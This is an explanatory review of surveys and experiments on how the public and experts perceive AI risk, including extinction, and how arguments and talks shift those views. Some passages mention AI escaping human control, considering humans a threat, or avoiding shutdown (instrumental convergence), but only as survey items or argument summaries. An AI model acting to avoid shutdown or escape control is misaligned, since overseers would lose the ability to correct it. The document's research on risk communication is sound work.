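| AI destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| AI has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 | 51 | 27 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −12 | −47 | 39 | 23 |
| AI destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |

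The public gave criminal misuse the highest risk score of all 71 statements, which fits the Quinnipiac result. The experts thought misuse even more likely than the public did. The two groups differed most on the speculative statements, where the public was much less inclined than the experts to rule out a conscious, hostile or uncontrollable AI within a decade.

On average, the public leaned towards expecting humans to lose control of AI and against expecting AI to destroy humanity. Some participants may have imagined machines being in charge but people surviving. Others may have meant something closer to the slow regulation in Pew's quotation. The ratings don't show which they meant.

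Some of the ratings are hard to take at face value. The German public rated AI supervising their private lives as worse (−51) than AI destroying humanity (−43). Presumably very few would choose extinction over surveillance if they thought about it. But each person made 75 of these ratings, and half the participants finished the survey in under 10 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues accept that the method captures quick emotional reactions more than careful thought.

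The expert scores are rougher still. Each of the 119 experts rated only 15 statements, so about 25 of them rated any one. The 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is probably too large to be noise, but these experts were mostly academics in Germany, and other groups see the risks differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts from around the world rated 24 risks, and dangerous AI capabilities were among the five they expected to cause the most severe harm in the next five years. Severe harm can fall well short of extinction, so the two results may not conflict. Still, the experts who were calmer than the public in the first study may differ from those in other studies.

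### How extinction can worry everyone and still come last

Most Americans say they are concerned about AI and human survival, yet extinction ranks low when people compare it with other worries. These findings are consistent because rating a worry on its own and ranking it against others measure different things.

A pollster asks residents of two hypothetical towns to rate their worry about five dangers from 0 to 10. Within each town, everyone gives the same answers. The pollster counts a score of 5 or more as "concerned".

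| Danger | Score in the first town | Score in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 10 | 3 |
| Job loss | 9 | 2 |
| False information | 8 | 1 |
| Loss of privacy | 7 | 0 |
| Human extinction | 6 | 4 |

Everyone in the first town is concerned about extinction but ranks it last, while nobody in the second is concerned about it but everyone ranks it first. The first town is more worried about extinction even though it ranks it lower. A newspaper could truthfully report that the first town "fears AI extinction" or that it "puts AI extinction at the bottom of the list", and readers would get opposite impressions.

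Real surveys have the same problem. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey asking AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. More named the control or alignment of future systems, and a much larger group named the ways people use AI outside the laboratory. Respondents gave only their greatest worry, so the other 97% may include many researchers who take extinction seriously.

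Extinction does not come last in every list either. In the German survey, its average risk score was 42, above the average of 35 for all 71 statements. But in experiments reported by Neuroscience News, University of Zurich researchers found that people tend to worry more about nearer harms. Some campaigners also think warnings of extinction are a poor way to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in detail in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

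People can have good reasons for ranking extinction low. They may think it unlikely or far off, or see nothing they can do about it, while a scam could cost them money this week. Answers also depend on whose risk the question is about. Participants in Clearer Thinking's study of 16 worries about AI were more concerned about its effects on society than on themselves. When asked about their own lives, 36% chose one of the two lowest levels of concern and 35% chose one of the two highest. A pollster who wants to know whether people would support action to prevent extinction would do better to ask directly than to infer it from a ranking.

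### Do people who know more worry more?

The evidence on how knowledge of AI relates to worry is mixed, and much of it relies on people's own ratings of their knowledge. In the German survey, people who scored higher on a scale of "AI readiness" saw slightly less risk in AI. The correlation was −0.175, so readiness accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people in perceived risk. Its correlation with perceived benefit was a little stronger, at 0.274. The scale, which Brauner and colleagues adapted from one for medical students, combines understanding of AI with confidence in using it, so it may well be the confidence that goes with lower worry.

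People who know more about ChatGPT tend to see greater risks. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who have used it, by contrast, tend to recognise its benefits. If this holds more widely, surveys that measure familiarity without separating knowledge from use could find either result, depending on which their questions emphasise.

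In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse. This is compatible with the finding that heavy users worry less than other people, since everyone could become more worried over time while heavy users remain the least worried group.

*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students and recent graduates, most of them in computing or data science at one American university. Respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and job displacement, from 1 to 5. They then read descriptions of ten uses of AI that didn't mention the risks, and rated how risky each use seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

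Concern about the named risks averaged 3.70, compared with 2.98 for the ten uses. (The paper also gives an average of 3.10 for the uses, but the individual scores average 2.98.) Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, while a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits scored 3.14. Students were least willing to adopt the uses they thought riskiest. Autonomous drones that respond to threats had the highest risk score and the lowest willingness score.

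Computing and data science students were more concerned about the named risks than students in other fields. However, they did not see significantly more risk in the ten uses and were more willing to adopt them. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity with the technology makes students overconfident.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A smart-home assistant is one product, while "privacy" covers everything from advertising to police surveillance, so a student can worry less about the assistant than about privacy in general without having missed anything. Naming a danger also prompts people to worry about it, as in polls. The comparison between fields is weak too, because only 23 students came from other subjects.

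The study didn't test what students knew about AI, so it cannot show whether those who understood AI better were more worried. About a quarter rated their own knowledge as proficient or expert, but there is little evidence on how well such ratings match test scores. If using AI raises confidence faster than knowledge, researchers who rely on self-ratings could easily mistake an effect of confidence for an effect of understanding.

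### What AI literacy tests leave out

AI literacy means the ability to use AI, communicate with it and judge it critically. Researchers measure it with knowledge tests, self-ratings and practical projects. Li and colleagues divide it into understanding how the technology works, understanding its effects on society, and knowing how to use it. They cite a review that found most measures cover only one of these. Explaining misalignment involves the first two, because it means connecting how developers train a system with what the system might later do to other people. A test that covers only one would probably not show whether someone understands misalignment.

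Their own survey comes closer to testing whether people understand how AI goes wrong. They gave 960 American adults scenarios, based on real incidents, about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, a user cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The 24 scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists checked which failures each one illustrated.

Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when developers collect data or decide how to design and release a system. This matters for misalignment, which would also begin during development and might not be visible in a system's ordinary answers. But the scenarios covered everyday failures, so they didn't test whether people understand how a capable system might escape control.

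Other studies measure concern about loss of control without testing whether people understand it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether writing about AI as if it were a person changes people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with statements of concern about humans losing control to AI, but someone who agrees strongly may be thinking of a film. They also did a writing task before and after the reading, to show whether they came to describe AI in more human terms. A similar task could show how people think a loss of control would happen.

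No published survey of the general public appears to test whether people can explain misalignment, though one would not be hard to write. Researchers could ask, "How might an AI system cause a disaster that nobody wanted?" and have two people independently mark each answer for the steps of the explanation it includes, such as developers rewarding something other than what they want. They could then describe an unfamiliar system and ask what might go wrong, which someone who had only memorised a slogan would struggle to answer. The marking would have to let people who doubt the risk score as highly as people who believe in it.

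## How far do written arguments and public talks change people's minds?

Most people who read a short argument that AI could destroy humanity give the same estimate of the danger afterwards as before. Longer articles change opinions more clearly, though usually by less than one point on a seven-point scale. At a public talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% in about an hour. This looks much larger than the effect of short arguments mostly because of the choice of statistic, and without a control group, we can't tell how much of the remaining change the talk caused.

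### Short arguments for existential risk

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has tested the arguments most directly. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, with 500 in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

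Ten of the arguments came from the project's list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024). One was about capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and others were about the speed of change or the opinions of experts. An eleventh, used as a control, was only about AI contributing to music production, but Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

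Before reading anything, participants put the risk at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. In the main poll, 65% gave the same estimate afterwards, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding the control argument. This is weak evidence that the arguments worked. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered theirs, and a gap that large would occur about 7 times in 100 if each person had been equally likely to go either way.

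The control argument makes the result look even weaker. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, as a control should, but third from the top in how compelling people found it. So compellingness ratings seem to be a poor guide to whether an argument changed someone's mind. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Grace and Young call the poll "small and scrappy" and say they did not check it carefully for errors.

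The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people who warn about AI often use it. A reader of the post suggested this was because the argument used 5% as an example of the substantial probability that experts put on extinction. Someone who started at 24% and deferred to the experts would have lowered their estimate.

### What the answer format did to the numbers

Participants gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. Those who used a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace and Young think this is because it is hard to hit the same number twice on a slider. Someone who believes the risk is 10% might land on 12% the first time and 9% the second, and the data would show a fall of 3 points even though their opinion hadn't changed.

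Buttons, by contrast, can hide large changes. One button covered 5% to 25%, so a person whose estimate rose from 8% to 20% would press it both times, while a smaller rise, from 24% to 26%, would move them to the next button. Even so, people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with typed numbers, which surprised Grace and Young.

Before reading any argument, people also gave much lower estimates when they answered with buttons. Young's explanation is that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. To calculate averages, the researchers converted each range to a single number using something like the geometric mean. For the 5–25% button this is √(5 × 25), or about 11%, while the ordinary midpoint is 15%. The choice of method doesn't affect the measured change for someone who presses the same button twice, but it can alter the change by several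 points for someone who switches, which is more than the average effect of the arguments.

### Longer articles

A much larger experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, tested framing, which means stressing some aspects of an issue over others. In May 2024, the researchers showed American adults a one-sentence definition of AI and randomly assigned them to read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or nothing else. The two articles covered the same topics, including jobs, health care and education.

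All answers were on seven-point scales. Compared with the 1,330 people who saw only the definition, the 829 who read about benefits expected AI's effects on society to be 0.40 points more positive. The 877 who read about risks expected them to be 0.80 points more negative. The risks article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The benefits article increased support for development by 0.24 but did not significantly change views on regulation.

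The warning had two to three times the effect of the good news. However, the warning dealt mostly with harms such as surveillance and students no longer learning to write, so the experiment does not show how people respond to arguments about extinction. The experiment also probably overstates how much an article affects an ordinary reader. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page but had no equivalent rule for the group that was given no article. This left the two article groups with more attentive people than the third group.

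Shorter messages change people's minds less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a single sentence, either about AI solving the world's problems or about its dangers, including the end of humanity. According to the 2025 paper, 59% of the first group and 55% of the second supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw neither sentence. Adding pictures, including ones of menacing AIs from films, made no difference.

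For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna tested three articles about existential risk on 1,200 Americans. All three explained that misuse or loss of control of AI could end in catastrophe. One focused on the danger, another focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third described the danger first and then the efforts. A control group read none of them. After the frightening article, 9% of people called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The mixed article raised perceived risk less, and the hopeful one raised it least. All three increased support for a federal regulator, and the differences between their effects were small enough to be due to chance.

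The frightening article would probably have had a larger effect if readers had found it as credible as the others. But the study used only one article for each tone, so the difference could come from something in the writing other than tone. Johanna also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of the significant results are flukes.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) tested whole essays. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, assigned readers one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random. Four essays, including one of his own, argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Those who read about AI ended up significantly more concerned than those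 who read about simulations, but no AI essay was clearly more persuasive than another.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Researchers find much larger effects when they ask people to describe how their own views changed. In Wilson's pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of 100 participants said that a text about AI risk had made them more concerned, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of regulation. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including reading the text, answering the questions and filling in the payment form.

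Wilson wants to build a mass movement to slow AI development and ran the study to find out which messages would help. Twenty participants were friends and family, and the other 80 were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each read one of four texts. The first was about experts' warnings, and the second was about AI systems that take their goals literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company, and the fourth was a story about gradually losing control to AI.

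Wilson did not measure participants' concern before the reading and had no control group. Afterwards, participants could say they were less concerned, that nothing had changed, or that they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five options were increases, which hints at what the researcher expected.

Asking people how their attitude has changed is also a poor way to measure change. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that people often answer with their current attitude instead. Someone who has worried about AI for years may choose "much more concerned" because it is the closest available answer to "very concerned". In Graham and Coppock's experiments, people exaggerated much less if they could first state their opinion.

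They also propose asking people what they would think if they had never received the information. SurveyMonkey, an online survey company, compared this method with the usual one in a survey about a new COVID variant. It reported that 39% said yes when asked directly whether they had become more concerned, while the alternative method put the figure at 17%. If the same ratio applied to Wilson's study, the 79% would fall to about 34%, but there is no particular reason to expect a ratio from a pandemic survey to hold for AI.

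Results for the text about experts depend heavily on the measure. In Wilson's study, 80% of the people who read it said they were more concerned. But when Grace and Young asked people for an estimate before and after a similar argument, that argument did worse than all the others.

Wilson also reports that the texts had a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a statistic called Cohen's f. In this analysis, the statistic measures how much scores differed between the four texts, not the effect of reading any of them. The story about losing control had the highest average score, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

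### The Harvard talk

The Harvard event in March 2026 began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares on the argument that advanced AI could cause extinction. A 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin and 13 minutes of audience questions followed. Before and after the event, attendees estimated existential risk by choosing one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

Kestin and Soares report that the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which they count as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers they could match, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

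The median exaggerates the change because people answered in ranges. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th when they are sorted from lowest to highest, and it can only stay where it is or jump to another range. If 44 people had been above the 60% line before the talk, one more person crossing it would have been enough to cause the 20-point rise. The average is a better guide to how much the audience as a whole changed its mind.

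Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise. Afterwards 96% agreed, a difference of two or three people. The share who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%.

People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
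|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with the others. They may have moved because the arguments were new to them, while the others had already taken them into account. But people with weak opinions are also easier to sway by other means, such as a confident speaker or the mood of the room. The fall among experts comes from two people.

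Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had known a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that people felt surer after spending an hour on the subject, whether or not they had understood it.

### Readers who work on AI

AI experts also changed their views little after reading about the risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages, each of which took less than five minutes to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing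 the malicious use of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews and may become defensive. Some participants disliked what they read, and one objected that trends on a graph cannot be used to predict the future.

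However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. We also can't assume that these experts already knew the arguments, since 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. At Harvard, "expert level" described people who considered themselves experts on the arguments about existential risk, whereas Field's participants were experts on AI.

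### Hearing both sides

In Grace and Young's first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, which seem to have reversed the result. Of the 40 people polled, 7 raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 gave the same answer. A gap that large among the 28 who changed their answers would occur by chance about once in 80 times, so this is stronger evidence than the small rise in the main poll. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth polls, after the researchers removed the counterarguments. But different people took part in each poll, and 40 people is a small sample.

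Participants may have found the objections convincing, or they may have taken the mere presence of a list of objections as a sign that the argument was weak. A reader of the post suggested testing this by adding a reply to each counterargument. If estimates then recovered, people would at least be responding to what they read. If estimates fell further, the amount of disagreement alone might be putting people off.

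The Harvard event was close to this suggestion. Kestin raised objections, for instance that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and Soares could answer each one immediately. Far more people moved up than down. But nobody heard a version without the objections, so this does not show that a two-sided discussion is more persuasive than a one-sided one. Soares also had 13 minutes to make his case before the conversation.

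More discussion does not necessarily lead people to agree. In a forecasting project, people who doubted the danger from AI debated it online and in video calls with people who took it seriously. The median doubter's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

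### Why the talk seems to do more than the text

The average rose by 6.4 points after the Harvard talk and by 1.3 points in Grace and Young's main poll. The 20-point rise at Harvard is a change in the median, and about three quarters of the gap between it and the 1.3-point rise disappears when both studies use the average. There are several possible reasons for the remaining difference of about 5 points.

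One plausible explanation is that an hour with a speaker gives people more to think about than a short summary. People could also ask about whatever was bothering them. But length doesn't explain much of the difference between the written messages. The mock news article on risks took a couple of minutes to read and moved expectations by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, or about 13% of its range. The essays on Slate Star Codex were far longer and moved concern by about 6% of the range. The questions and readers were different, so this doesn't mean that shorter is better, but a long message doesn't guarantee a large effect.

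The audience had also chosen to come, so they were presumably more willing than most people to consider the argument. Their average estimate before the talk was about twice that of Grace and Young's participants. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered the first survey but had no matching answer to the second. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the talk's effect.

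High starting estimates also inflated the average rise, because the answer ranges were unevenly spaced. Moving up one range counted as 20 points for someone in the middle of the scale but 10 for someone who began at "under 5%". The same talk could therefore produce a smaller average rise in a more sceptical audience, even if just as many people moved up one range.

Question wording probably explains less. Both surveys told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so that instruction cannot explain the rise by itself. It may have had more effect after the talk, because people then had a much clearer idea of what unimpeded development could lead to. Grace and Young's question also had a condition, that humanity develops very advanced AI.

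The biggest problem is the missing control group. The written studies vary a lot in this respect:

| Message | Comparison | Same question before and after | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard talk | None | Yes | No |
| Grace and Young's short arguments | Argument about AI and music | Yes | No |
| Wilson's four texts | None | No | No |
| Mock articles on benefits and risks | Definition of AI only | No | No |
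| Johanna's three articles | Control group | No | No |
| Passages for AI experts | News article without extinction | Yes | No |
| Slate Star Codex essays | Unrelated essay | For about half of the readers | After one month |

Wilson's study is weaker because it didn't ask a question beforehand, but this matters much less in studies with random assignment and a control group. Asking people twice may not affect their answers much either. On Slate Star Codex, readers who rated their concern before the essay changed in the same way as those who didn't.

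Social pressure to agree with the speaker is a more likely problem at Harvard, and a comparison with the audience of an unrelated book talk would not remove it. A simple improvement would be to survey a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half by email a week later, which would also show whether any changes lasted.

The talk probably persuaded some people, especially newcomers. It is much less clear that talks work better than written arguments, because no study has randomly assigned people to hear Soares or read the same arguments.

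### Do the changes last?

Only the Slate Star Codex experiment followed up with its participants. After a month, about two-thirds of the rise in concern remained, and all four groups that had read about AI were still significantly more concerned than the group that had read about simulations. In Alexander's rounded figures, concern rose by 0.5 points and then fell by 0.2.

Only 2,347 of the original 3,627 people answered the second survey, and they may have been the ones most interested in the subject. If the missing third had lost all their extra concern, the lasting rise across all the original respondents would be about 0.2 points instead of 0.3. One commenter also suspected that readers were being polite to a writer they liked. Alexander hoped that readers would have forgotten by the following year which essay they had read, but other commenters replied that they expected to remember.

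The experiment is also ten years old. Only about 2% of the blog's readers had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and 60% knew it fairly well, which was very unusual in 2016. Readers with only "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, but the data on how long this lasted were too noisy for a firm conclusion. People could then go a month without seeing much news about AI. Today, someone who reads an essay about AI risk will probably see dozens of other stories about AI before a researcher follows up, and these could either reinforce the essay's effect or overwhelm it.

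## Does talk of extinction distract people or put them off?

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people less concerned about the harm AI does today. It is less clear whether it moves them to act. In the main test, from October 2025, messages about extinction did worse than messages about jobs or children, but participants only chose between messages and did not have to act on them. The test also came before the news of summer 2026, which may have made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

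### The case that doomsday is a distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics objected that the harm AI was already doing to people needed attention first. Earlier that month, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) had responded to similar warnings that experts had spoken about AI's present risks for years. In an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, where both are professors, they wrote that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects now.

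*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) used the statement to criticise the people who signed it. It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that in 2023 there was a pandemic and a war that could have turned nuclear. It also argued that if company leaders really believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed them to governments.

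The journal *Nature* published the best-known version of the argument that June, in an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the idea of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights. Price suggests that even this rate is only a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the whole species. On this view, critics who want to set extinction aside would have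 to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just speculative. Price also sees no reason to choose between present and future risks, since good regulation would have to deal with both.

His rule helps to decide how small a risk is worth attention, but not whether warnings about extinction take attention away from bias or job loss. *Nature*'s editors could accept the rule and still think that companies benefit from the change of subject. Whether the warnings distract people is a factual question, and in 2023 neither side had experimental evidence on it.

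### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the University of Zurich experiments mentioned earlier, which tested whether warnings about extinction distract the public. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

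Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

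Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the later experiments they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows both groups' ratings.

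| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | No |
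| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 6% or 7% of the range of the five-point scale, about half the effect of the 400-word mock article on AI's risks. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also went up. The clearest of these increases, from February, is the opposite of what distraction would cause, and may mean that bad news about AI makes people more suspicious of AI in general.

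The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance after correction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a scale nine points wide, which could easily be due to chance. The experiments therefore can't rule out a slight distraction effect on this measure, but they give little reason to expect a large one.

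People also rated AI as much more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and present harms as much more likely, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms, which goes a little further than their data because none of these questions asked how worried people were. The German survey suggests that ratings of likelihood are a poor guide to worry. Someone can think biased hiring software is far more likely than extinction and still be more afraid of extinction.

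Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odd because human extinction would seem to matter far more than a wave of false news stories. They may have answered quickly, or had something milder than extinction in mind.

### What a survey can't show about newsrooms and parliaments

Survey participants can raise all of their ratings at once, because worrying about one risk doesn't require them to worry less about another. But newspaper editors have limited pages and reporters, and lawmakers have limited time. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction can't use it to examine bias in hiring. Much of the critics' argument was about the attention of people like editors and lawmakers, and about who gains from it, so the critics could still be right even if every number in the table is correct.

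Price notes that officials discussed existential risk in the White House and Downing Street in 2023, before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. But this doesn't show what those officials would otherwise have worked on. They might have spent the time on bias and job loss, or paid little attention to AI. Researchers could look for evidence by counting news stories and hearings about present harms before and after coverage of extinction surged.

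The experiments also measured people's reactions right after they read five headlines. Months of alarming coverage could have a different effect, for instance if people grew tired of the subject.

### Do extinction messages move people to act?

Other critics take extinction seriously but worry that talking about it doesn't work. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to create a public movement, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

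They are campaigners. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one works for the campaign agency Blue State, and one works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want public pressure to produce regulation that also guards against catastrophe, so they have no obvious reason to play down the risk of extinction. However, Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from its own survey in five countries, and the message test supported the strategy Seismic favoured.

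The test took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans from online panels. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random. Participants chose the most and the least compelling of the four, to show which would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from giving every message a high score.

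Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Participants were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk did worst.

The paper's summary says it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

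As with the two imaginary towns, one message has to rank last even if all 18 would persuade people to act. The test had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether extinction messages made people more willing to act, less willing, or neither. Participants said which messages they found compelling but took no action, and the music argument in Grace and Young's poll shows that an argument can seem compelling without changing anyone's mind.

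Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better or worse.

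In focus groups, people cared a great deal about AI and employment but rarely connected it with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs can therefore do best in a comparison because people care about the subject, without giving them any reason to write to a politician.

### Three proposed reasons

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological barriers to extinction messages. They acknowledge that they inferred these from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that the barriers apply to AI.

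One argument that talk of extinction puts people off is that people avoid thoughts of their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss whatever reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues think a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then provokes this reaction. At the Harvard talk on the book of that name, Kestin and Soares found that far more people raised their estimates of the risk than lowered them, although that audience had chosen to come.

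The results of the message test don't fit this explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Messages about children did better still, and people in focus groups on that theme repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In her dissertation on fear-based messages, Tannenbaum (2015) found that mentioning death did not simply put people off, because its effect depended on other things, including whether the recommended action would raise people's self-esteem.

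The next proposed barrier is that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and most people would guess much less. If AI systems start to improve themselves, progress could speed up in a way that seems unrealistic to people who expect steady change. This might explain why people don't find the danger urgent. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they may not need to understand the mathematics before they support slowing it down.

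The most plausible of the three explanations is that people have no personal point of reference for an AI takeover. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and almost everyone can draw on their own experience of work or childhood. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an apparent counterexample, because it raised concern about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers already knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages should work better once people can point to something real that has gone wrong.

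### Does fear without a suggested action make people look away?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. A fear appeal warns people that they will be harmed if they don't take a recommended step, as when an anti-smoking campaign shows pictures of damaged lungs.

On average, fear appeals work. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from experiments between 1962 and 2014, with more than 27,000 people, according to PsyPost (2015). The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of people who saw the message would score above the average for people who did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

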